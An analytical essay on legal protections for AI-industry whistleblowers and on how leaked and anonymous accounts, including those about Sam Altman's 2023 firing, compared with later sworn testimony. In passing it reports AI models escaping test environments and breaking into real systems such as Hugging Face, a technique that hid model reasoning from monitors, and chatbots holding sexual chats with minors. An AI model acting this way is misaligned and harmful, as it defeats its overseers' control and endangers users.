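California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, added protection for some warnings about dangers that aren't illegal. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Under the law's text on FindLaw, an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping with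 weapons of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk doesn't count, however large the damage.

Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents can use this part of the law. That might include everyone in information security or only a few people on a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. This matters because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes like this left the law much weaker than its supporters suggested.

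"Illusion" seems too strong, however, because SB 53 also helps people outside the safety team. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and prohibits materially misleading statements about those risks. Breaking these rules violates the law, so any employee may report it under the older statute.

Suppose the engineer's company promised in its framework to test every model for four weeks, but tested one for only a week. She could report the broken promise to the attorney general without predicting how many people might die. If the framework didn't specify a testing period, she would probably have to show that she belonged to the smaller group and had good reason to fear a catastrophe.

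An employee who sues over retaliation for a protected report must first show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. Her employer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. This would help the employee when the company gives an unrelated reason for firing her, as companies often do. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which is negligible for a company with OpenAI's revenue, so a lawsuit for damages is a much bigger deterrent.

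California's attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries will give the public some evidence of whether people use the law.

New York's law is broader in some ways. It covers contractors, and according to LawAI it can apply to a serious danger to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

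### The proposed federal law

No federal law generally protects AI employees who warn the government about a danger that isn't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues use the example of the Hugging Face break-in, saying it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen it and warned a government body would have been protected.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report problems to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. It covers reports of a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, and of security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI. Those who won a retaliation case would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and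 companies couldn't use contracts to make people waive these rights.

The bill would probably have covered the security memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's directors, but not the document he shared with outside researchers. The bill's list of people who can receive protected disclosures doesn't include reporters or outside evaluators.

In June 2026 senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act to pass in October. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against legislation with whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53.

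### Going to the press in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects some people who go to the press. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that badly neglects a safety test could be violating it.

An employee can report internally or go straight to a competent authority. The European Commission has a secure online tool for reports about AI. If an authority takes no appropriate action, usually within three months, the employee may make the information public. She may also go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority couldn't deal with the matter properly, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.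 If she meets these conditions, the directive also protects her from trade-secret claims over what she needed to disclose.

The EU whistleblower directive covers OpenAI staff in Dublin, but probably not their colleagues in San Francisco. The deadline for adopting it fell after Brexit, although Transformer suggested that many of its protections still apply in Britain. Google DeepMind's London staff can rely on an older British law instead. It can protect a disclosure to the press if the employee reasonably believes the information is true, isn't acting for personal gain, and has already raised the matter or has good reason to fear reprisals. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

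American employees have one limited right to talk to reporters. The National Labor Relations Act lets most staff below supervisor level act together over pay and working conditions, which can include going to the press. This might protect annotation workers who objected together to reading abusive material, if the company employed them directly, but it generally would not protect a researcher worried about a model's behaviour.

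The table shows the legal position, as of December 2026, of an employee who reasonably believes that an AI company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger.

| Who the employee tells | California | US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, for violations of law; some staff may also report catastrophic risks | Mainly fraud at listed companies, and other specific wrongdoing | Yes, for violations of the AI Act |
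| Regulator | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, for securities violations and other specific wrongdoing; no general protection for warnings about AI | Yes, for violations of the AI Act |
| Lawmaker | Unclear for members of Congress; yes for a public body holding an inquiry | Only on certain subjects, such as fraud at listed companies | Usually only if the conditions for going public are met |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | Usually only if the conditions for going public are met |
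| Reporter | No, except for some complaints about working conditions | No, except for some complaints about working conditions | Yes, if the conditions for going public are met |

The lack of protection for talking to outside evaluators became important when OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Representative Greg Casar wrote that the company seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a more cautious response from Charlie Bullock of LawAI. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

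Bullock has a point because a private group has no public duties and may have ties to a competitor. But regulators may lack the expertise to judge a warning, and LawAI's own analysis notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law. The European approach seems better to me than a complete ban or a general right to leak, because it gives authorities the first chance to act and still leaves employees an option if the authorities don't.

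### What the companies' own policies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced a shorter 2024 version, lets employees report concerns to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. Employees may also go to any outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. As written, the policy is clearer on this point than California law, which may not protect a report to a member of Congress.

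The policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct. It also lists taking documents outside OpenAI's systems, unless the law protects this, and using unapproved communication channels. An appendix for European staff, however, explains when the law may protect them if they go to the media. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) cited national security as a reason it still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

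AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI doubted that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court where they go beyond what the law requires. The policy also doesn't mention an appeals process or commit to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

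AIWI cites research that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. An internal report therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The high share doesn't necessarily mean that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, since most people who report anything probably start with their employer.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. It isn't meant to be a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said internal reports of such failures are legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI wanted to know which law the company was relying on. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no equivalent.

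### Legal demands that reach press contacts

A company can incidentally learn who reporters' sources are through a lawsuit about something else. In July 2024 OpenAI asked a federal judge in New York to make The New York Times hand over reporters' notes, interview memos and other files for the articles in the newspaper's copyright lawsuit against the company. OpenAI argued it needed them to establish which parts of the articles were the newspaper's original work. The Times called the request unprecedented and accused OpenAI of harassment.

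OpenAI's argument had some logic, since copyright doesn't protect facts or other people's words. But the newspaper was suing over millions of articles, and a reporter's notes can identify people whom the article calls only "a person familiar with the matter". A judge can limit such a request or restrict the files to the other side's lawyers, though that may not reassure a source who fears exposure. OpenAI's request is not known to have exposed anyone.

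In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. AIWI reports that more than seven groups received subpoenas, and that OpenAI wanted their communications with Musk, information about their funding and their discussions of SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, one of the groups, said OpenAI also asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

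OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the criticism. That could justify asking who funded a group, but hardly asking for a list of every reporter the group had called. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

California's shield law protects journalists and may not cover an advocacy group. A reporter could refuse to name a former employee, but the nonprofit that introduced them might still have to fight a subpoena for the introduction email, which names them both. An insider who wants to be introduced to a reporter would be safer asking a lawyer to do it.

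## How anonymous accounts compare with later sworn evidence

Lawsuits can expose sources, but they also produce evidence that lets outsiders check what anonymous sources said. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they asked witnesses about the board's decision to fire him in November 2023. Reporters had been using unnamed sources to describe that decision since it was made.

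### How private messages reached the courtroom

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions. A witness who knowingly lies in a deposition about something that matters to the case commits perjury. The lawyers then choose which documents to offer as exhibits and which parts of the depositions to play for the jury.

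Ilya Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial copy posted online, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asks Sutskever about the 52-page memo he had written on Altman for three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. A copy survived, and Musk's lawyers marked it as Exhibit 19.

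Exhibit 20 was Keach Hagey's article about the firing, which The Wall Street Journal published on 28 March 2025. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read sentences from it to Sutskever, who was under oath, and asked whether they were true.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, and heard Sutskever and Altman testify in person. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the exhibits included 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged in 14 hours while he was trying to get his job back.

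The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported, so it never decided whether Altman had lied to anyone. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The trial therefore put a lot of evidence on the public record without any findings about it.

The court did not examine the journalism itself. Tech Brew reported that the judge quickly stopped Molo when he brought up the New Yorker investigation of Altman. Altman's lawyers later accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in his questioning.

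### What witnesses said about the firing

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that jurors heard Toner describe a pattern of behaviour and McCauley describe "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. Murati said Altman had undermined her, but that her criticism was "completely management related".

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to a later report in The Mendocino Voice (2026).

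None of these explanations resembles the early theory that an alarming breakthrough led to the firing. But safety was part of the dispute, because some of the alleged lies were about safety approvals. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes GPT-4's deployment in India as one of the board's red flags. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the Journal's account, Microsoft had tested the model there without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee, and Altman had not told the board.

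### Eight claims from unnamed sources

The table compares eight claims that news outlets attributed to unnamed sources with evidence that came out later. Four are from the Journal article. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* describes it as an excerpt from Hagey's book that drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman who had already concluded that the board was right to fire him, lists the article's main claims in *OpenAI #12*. The claim about Murati's memo comes from a New York Times story summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati reportedly involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024).

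"Confirmed" means that a document or sworn testimony from someone involved supports the substance of the claim, whether or not a court has ruled on it.

| Claim | Outlet and date | Sources as described | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders, including Sutskever, discussed removing Toner from the board | The New York Times, 21 November 2023 | "A person involved in the conversations" | In the *Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he discussed it with Altman and at one point supported it | Confirmed |
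| A letter about the Q* project was a catalyst for the firing | Reuters, 22 November 2023 | Two sources "familiar with the matter" | Toner cited a pattern of behaviour and no single cause, Ortutay and O'Brien reported | Contradicted as the catalyst; the letter's existence is untested |
| Senior leaders approached the board about Altman | Time, December 2023 | Two people familiar with the directors' thinking | Toner said that Sutskever had confided his concerns; McCauley also mentioned complaints from senior leaders | Confirmed |
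| Murati wrote Altman a private memo and took questions about him to the board | The New York Times, March 2024 | Unnamed sources | Field describes a 2022 document of complaints and Toner's testimony about Murati's role | Partly confirmed |
| Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, largely backed by Murati's screenshots | The Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | Dozens of interviews with insiders | Sutskever confirmed the memo and said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati | Confirmed |
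| Altman falsely told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review | The Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | As above | Murati testified that his statement was untrue; Altman denies being dishonest | Partly confirmed |
| Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | The Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | As above | No specific testimony known | Untested |
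| Sutskever expected employees to cheer the firing | The Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | As above | Sutskever said he had not | Contradicted |

Three of the eight claims are confirmed, but that is not an accuracy rate for anonymous reporting. These claims could be checked because they concern a man whose honesty was an issue in a lawsuit, and because both sides could afford to question everyone involved. A claim about a cancelled safety test at another company may never come up in court. The total also depends on how the claims are chosen, and would be different if the Journal article were split into 20 statements instead of four.

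The claim in the first row held up well, although it came from a single unnamed person, a kind of sourcing that people often criticise. It has held up better than the claim about Q*, which had two sources.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

A deployment safety board was supposed to review models like GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, before release. The Journal reported that Altman told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review, but that OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying so. Windows Central reported that Altman's statement appeared in a screenshot purportedly from Murati's Slack channel.

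Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati gave much the same account under oath. She said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and that his version didn't match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

Murati's account is strong evidence that Altman and Kwon told her different things, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because she wasn't describing a conversation between them that she had heard. Altman could have misunderstood a lawyer's answer, or Kwon could have given two different answers. Kwon is the obvious person to ask, but no testimony from him on this point seems to have been widely reported.

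The memo looks like a second source for the accusation. One section, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", includes screenshots. A reporter who obtained the memo could have proved it was genuine and concluded that two senior executives had caught Altman in the same lie.

Eddy's questions showed that there was only one source, Murati, who had provided all the screenshots in that section. Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He didn't retract the accusation, and said he had since learned no facts that changed his view.

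Other parts of the memo had the same weakness. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after talking to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He also wrote, again based on what Murati had told him, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. When Eddy asked why he hadn't checked with Brockman, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

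The memo proves that Sutskever made these accusations to the directors, but it doesn't prove that they were true. He suggested in it that the directors might want to talk to some of the people involved, but he didn't know whether they did.

The claim about GPT-4 Turbo also grew as people repeated it. The day after the jury watched Murati's testimony, Molo questioned David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side. The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo contended Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct. But he was only giving an opinion on the facts as Molo described them, and Murati had testified that the model did go through the board. Someone who read only about Schizer's testimony could easily think an expert had confirmed under oath something that an eyewitness had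 contradicted.

### What Sutskever was thinking

The Journal article also described Sutskever's private thoughts, and Eddy asked him about two of these passages. According to one, he had waited until the board's make-up made it possible to replace Altman. Sutskever agreed and said he had wanted a board on which most members were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The other passage said the employees' anger astounded him because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". He corrected this, saying he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

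Sutskever said that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and didn't know who had. If so, both descriptions came from other people or from documents, although the article stated them as facts about his mind. Somebody else could easily have known about the first. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The second was probably harder to know. A colleague who saw how shocked he was might have guessed that he had expected applause, and that guess could have been turned into a statement of fact before publication.

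Sutskever's testimony about his own expectations isn't fully reliable either. He was answering nearly two years later, and having expected indifference makes him look less naive than having expected cheers would. He may also have said something hopeful to a colleague and forgotten it. Still, if a reporter hasn't interviewed someone, "colleagues thought he expected support" is safer than a statement about what he expected, and it lets readers know whose impression they are getting.

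### When the source and the witness may be the same person

Testimony is less useful as confirmation if the witness was also the reporter's source. Mowshowitz guessed from the Journal article's content that Murati was one of its sources, but made clear that he had no private information. If he is right, her testimony about GPT-4 Turbo carries more weight than what she told the Journal, since she could be prosecuted for lying, but it isn't independent confirmation. If he is wrong, the Journal may have heard the story from someone who had read Sutskever's memo, in which case it would still trace back to Murati.

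Toner's testimony has a similar problem. She had criticised Altman on the record in May 2024, when *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her as saying that the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She would have had to contradict herself in public to tell the court something very different. Some of what she knew was also second-hand. The Journal had reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of a research paper, and that McCauley had said no such thing. Toner described this under oath too, but she wasn't part of Altman's conversation with Sutskever.

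Documents from before the firing are better evidence on this point, because nobody wrote them to support a later story. In a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022, Murati told Altman that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos. She wrote this more than a year before the board fired him and about two years before she left to start a rival company, so neither the lawsuit nor that company can have influenced it.

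The 2022 document also shows that Murati put complaints about Altman in writing, though it may not be the memo described in the Times story about her. In 2024, she disputed that she had taken her concerns to the board. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor" in their decision, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so. Murati criticised the board's process and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. The Times's sources seem to have been right about how much she mattered. It is still unclear whether she went to the directors or, as she has said, they came to her.

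The witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he testified that he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had reasons both to harm OpenAI and to protect it. His confirmation of the memo is somewhat more convincing because it was awkward for a company he partly owned. His admission that he had relied on second-hand information helped OpenAI, but it is believable because it also made him look careless.

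### What the lawyers left out and the reporters got wrong

The posted transcript contains fewer than 30 of the deposition's more than 350 pages. Sutskever's lawyers had another memo he had written, about Brockman, but had not given it to Musk's lawyers. They said nobody had asked for it, and Molo disagreed. OpenAI's lawyers complained that Molo's team had highlighted passages in the exhibits before handing them to the witness. Lawyers often argue about such things, but these disputes show that each side was trying to win a case rather than document the firing.

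Some of Toner's answers also helped OpenAI's side. She acknowledged that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story and had not looked at their personnel files, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), part of The Verge's running log of the trial. The complaints against Altman could still be true, but the directors did less to check them than a careful newsroom should do before publishing.

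Witnesses forget things as well. Sutskever recalled a weekend proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, but didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered her as the director most in favour, while she described the merger as an option worth considering among several difficult ones. Earlier in the log, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) noted that the answers Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, gave in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. She said that reviewing documents had helped her remember. That may well be true, but reviewing documents can also lead people to think they remember more than they do.

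Most people learn about testimony from news reports, which also contain mistakes. Bloomberg Government wrote that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she was talking about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better. Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and collected screenshots after directors asked for them.

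Even The Verge's log was inconsistent about the reason for the firing. One entry reported Toner saying that no single action had led to it. A later one summarised the main reason as Altman's lack of candour about his interest in an OpenAI start-up fund. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Altman testified he had held his position in the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it.

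## What leaks have changed and what they have cost

Sworn testimony can show whether an anonymous source was right, but not whether the story changed anything. AIWI has tried to trace the effects of leaks in its review of 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026. It classes 16 of them as AI safety cases, each involving anywhere from one insider to more than 30, and lists what it thinks each of these stories led to.

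AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protection and chose the cases itself, so it had little reason to include leaks that everyone ignored. The review therefore can't show how common leaks are or how often they work. AIWI also uses its categories loosely. The 16 cases include delays to OpenAI's data centres, which have little to do with safety, and a dispute over subpoenas in which most of the critics spoke under their own names.

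AIWI also tends to count whatever happened after a leak as an effect of it. After unnamed engineers revealed that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth model wasn't ready, it lists a 3.2% dip in Meta's share price, the hiring of a new chief AI officer and about 600 layoffs. But a company with a disappointing model would probably have reorganised even if nobody had told a reporter. The evidence of cause and effect is stronger when the company or authority gave the story as a reason for acting.

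### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta came close to this in August 2025. It confirmed that its leaked chatbot rules were authentic and acknowledged that it had removed the passages allowing romantic roleplay with children only after Reuters sent it questions. It didn't give those questions as its reason, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". But they had stayed in the rules until Reuters asked about them, so the questions very probably prompted the removal. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it wouldn't release the new version. In a letter to Meta on 19 August 2025, US senators complained that it was unclear what the revisions covered.

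The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), citing the reports. He demanded every draft of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and records of who had approved it. He could request the document by name because the leak had revealed its title. If he had known only that some chatbots behaved badly, his request would have had to be much vaguer.

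Ten days later, 44 state attorneys general sent a letter warning Meta and other AI companies not to harm children. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), focused on the internal Meta documents. The letter also mentioned other companies' chatbots that had allegedly encouraged suicide and murder. 404 Media noted that the letter cited reporting by The Wall Street Journal as well as Reuters.

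The leak's influence on federal regulators is less clear. In September the FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. Its announcement did not mention the leak. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) did, but it began with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had encouraged the inquiry partly because of reports that employees had warned their companies about the chatbots. The FTC might well have acted without the Reuters story.

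Meta also said at the end of August that its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, eating disorders and romance with teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) described this as a response to the revelations and to political pressure. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reported that the pause came a week before Meta was due to stand trial over harm to children. The trial seems a more likely reason for the pause than a story published five months earlier.

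In April 2025 Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who later obtained the rules, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users, including children. The passages were still in the rules that August, but Meta removed them within about two weeks of learning that Reuters had the text, perhaps because a company can more easily blame a malfunction for a chatbot's behaviour than for written rules that permit it.

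### The investigations of xAI

AIWI credits insiders with causing more at xAI than they could have. On 2 February 2026 Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* in The Washington Post, an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. The investigation reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

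French prosecutors raided X's offices the next day. AIWI lists the raid among the results of the story, but prosecutors are unlikely to have organised it overnight because of a newspaper article, and it was part of an investigation that had begun in January 2025. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reports that they opened the investigation after a French lawmaker complained about X's algorithms. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors investigate X over algorithm manipulation and Grok-generated harmful content*, they widened it in November 2025 to cover Holocaust denial by xAI's chatbot, Grok, and again in January 2026 to cover sexual deepfakes.

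Other authorities were also reacting to Grok's public output. The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026) reported that California's attorney general cited an "avalanche of reports" about material posted online in recent weeks when he announced an investigation on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The European Commission opened its investigation days after that estimate was published. The Post's article mentioned the Californian, British and European investigations, so it can't have prompted them.

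AIWI similarly claims that an earlier story, Business Insider's September 2025 report on requests for child sexual abuse material, triggered a criminal investigation in France, but that investigation was already eight months old. AIWI also attributes the accounts of such requests to more than 30 xAI workers. But according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025), Business Insider interviewed more than 30 workers, and 12 of them described exposure to explicit material, including these requests.

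AIWI says xAI made no reports in 2024 to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. Senator Grassley (2026) relied on information from NCMEC itself when he asked the company about its reporting. xAI (2026) replied that it had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. A monthly breakdown would help show whether xAI started reporting more after the Business Insider story.

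The former employees' accounts could still matter if a prosecutor has to prove that X's executives knew the risk. Anyone could see the images Grok made, but it took insiders to reveal that safety staff had warned managers beforehand. No authority is known to have cited the Post's article as evidence of what the executives knew.

### OpenAI's safety tests

AIWI lists three results of the Financial Times's April 2025 report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The evaluation group METR corroborated the report, the report "reshaped" debate about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities), and Congress took an interest. METR's corroboration is evidence that the report was true, not a result of it. The other two are hard to check because AIWI doesn't say which members of Congress took an interest or identify any passage of the framework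 that changed.

A better measure is whether OpenAI fixed the problems the sources described. According to AIWI, testers said that testing used to last six months, that they had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, and that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. If the story had worked, OpenAI might have given testers more time with its next model or let them test the final version. AIWI reports neither. OpenAI did hold back a model over safety in September 2026, but that was 17 months later, and a much more likely reason is that its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July.

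Leaks worked better at Meta, perhaps because the problem was easier to fix. Meta only had to delete some paragraphs that nobody wanted to defend. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements, within a week of Vox's first story, was similarly easy. Months of extra testing, by contrast, would delay a product while competitors released theirs.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon reached far more people by using his own name. In September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development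 and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Sanders already wanted AI regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems. Coxon's audience was therefore ready to believe him, and the bill might have come anyway. His invitation to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October is more clearly linked to what he said. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were also due to send representatives. The council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties collected from AI companies.

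An anonymous source can't answer lawmakers' questions at a hearing. But the Meta employee who gave Reuters the rules stayed anonymous and still got a specific policy changed, when Meta deleted its paragraph on children. Coxon's posts mostly warned about where the technology was heading, as many other people already had, and didn't identify a specific policy for Anthropic to change. He probably did more to make people worry about AI, although the number of people who saw his posts doesn't show how many changed their minds.

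### The costs

Technical leaks can clearly help competitors, though AI companies rarely say publicly what a competitor has learned from one, since that would confirm that the information was useful. The Information reported that a technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model while hiding more of its reasoning. Even without a description of the method, a rival could learn from the article that the approach was worth trying. If the rival then built a similar model, the leak would have hurt OpenAI's business and made another company's AI harder to monitor. Meta's leaked chatbot rules, by comparison, contained little that a competitor would want to copy.

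A leak about weak security could help an attacker in the same way, though there doesn't seem to be a public example of this at an AI company.

There is some evidence that fear of leaks affects how executives write. Ilya Sutskever, for example, used a disappearing email to send his memo about Sam Altman. If the directors' copy had vanished as he intended, Musk's lawyers might never have been able to question him about it. It isn't known whether Dario Amodei has written less openly since his memo about OpenAI leaked. If he has, Anthropic's employees have lost valuable insight into what their chief executive really thinks, which few people at a company of that size normally get to read.

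Leaks can also make a company suspicious of its safety researchers, who often have a reason to warn the public and need outside contacts for their work. Mikita Balesni, for instance, was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang a month after the Astra article. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on models that people can't monitor.

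They didn't explain how. Companies may be less willing to accept limits after reading that a competitor has gained an advantage by exceeding them. The three were in a good position to know whether the article had damaged the negotiations, so their statement is better evidence than the timing alone. But the statement also supports their defence that they had no reason to leak, and none of the other companies involved is known to have confirmed it.

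The article also did some good by bringing the problem to public attention, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded the next day. The researchers' letter quotes him as calling the ability to monitor models' reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

According to the letter, the firings left everyone at OpenAI "guessing where the line is" on contact with outsiders. Much of this harm came from how OpenAI responded to the leak. The company could have looked for the source and also published the clear rules for working with outside safety groups that the three asked for. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the evaluators it announced in November.

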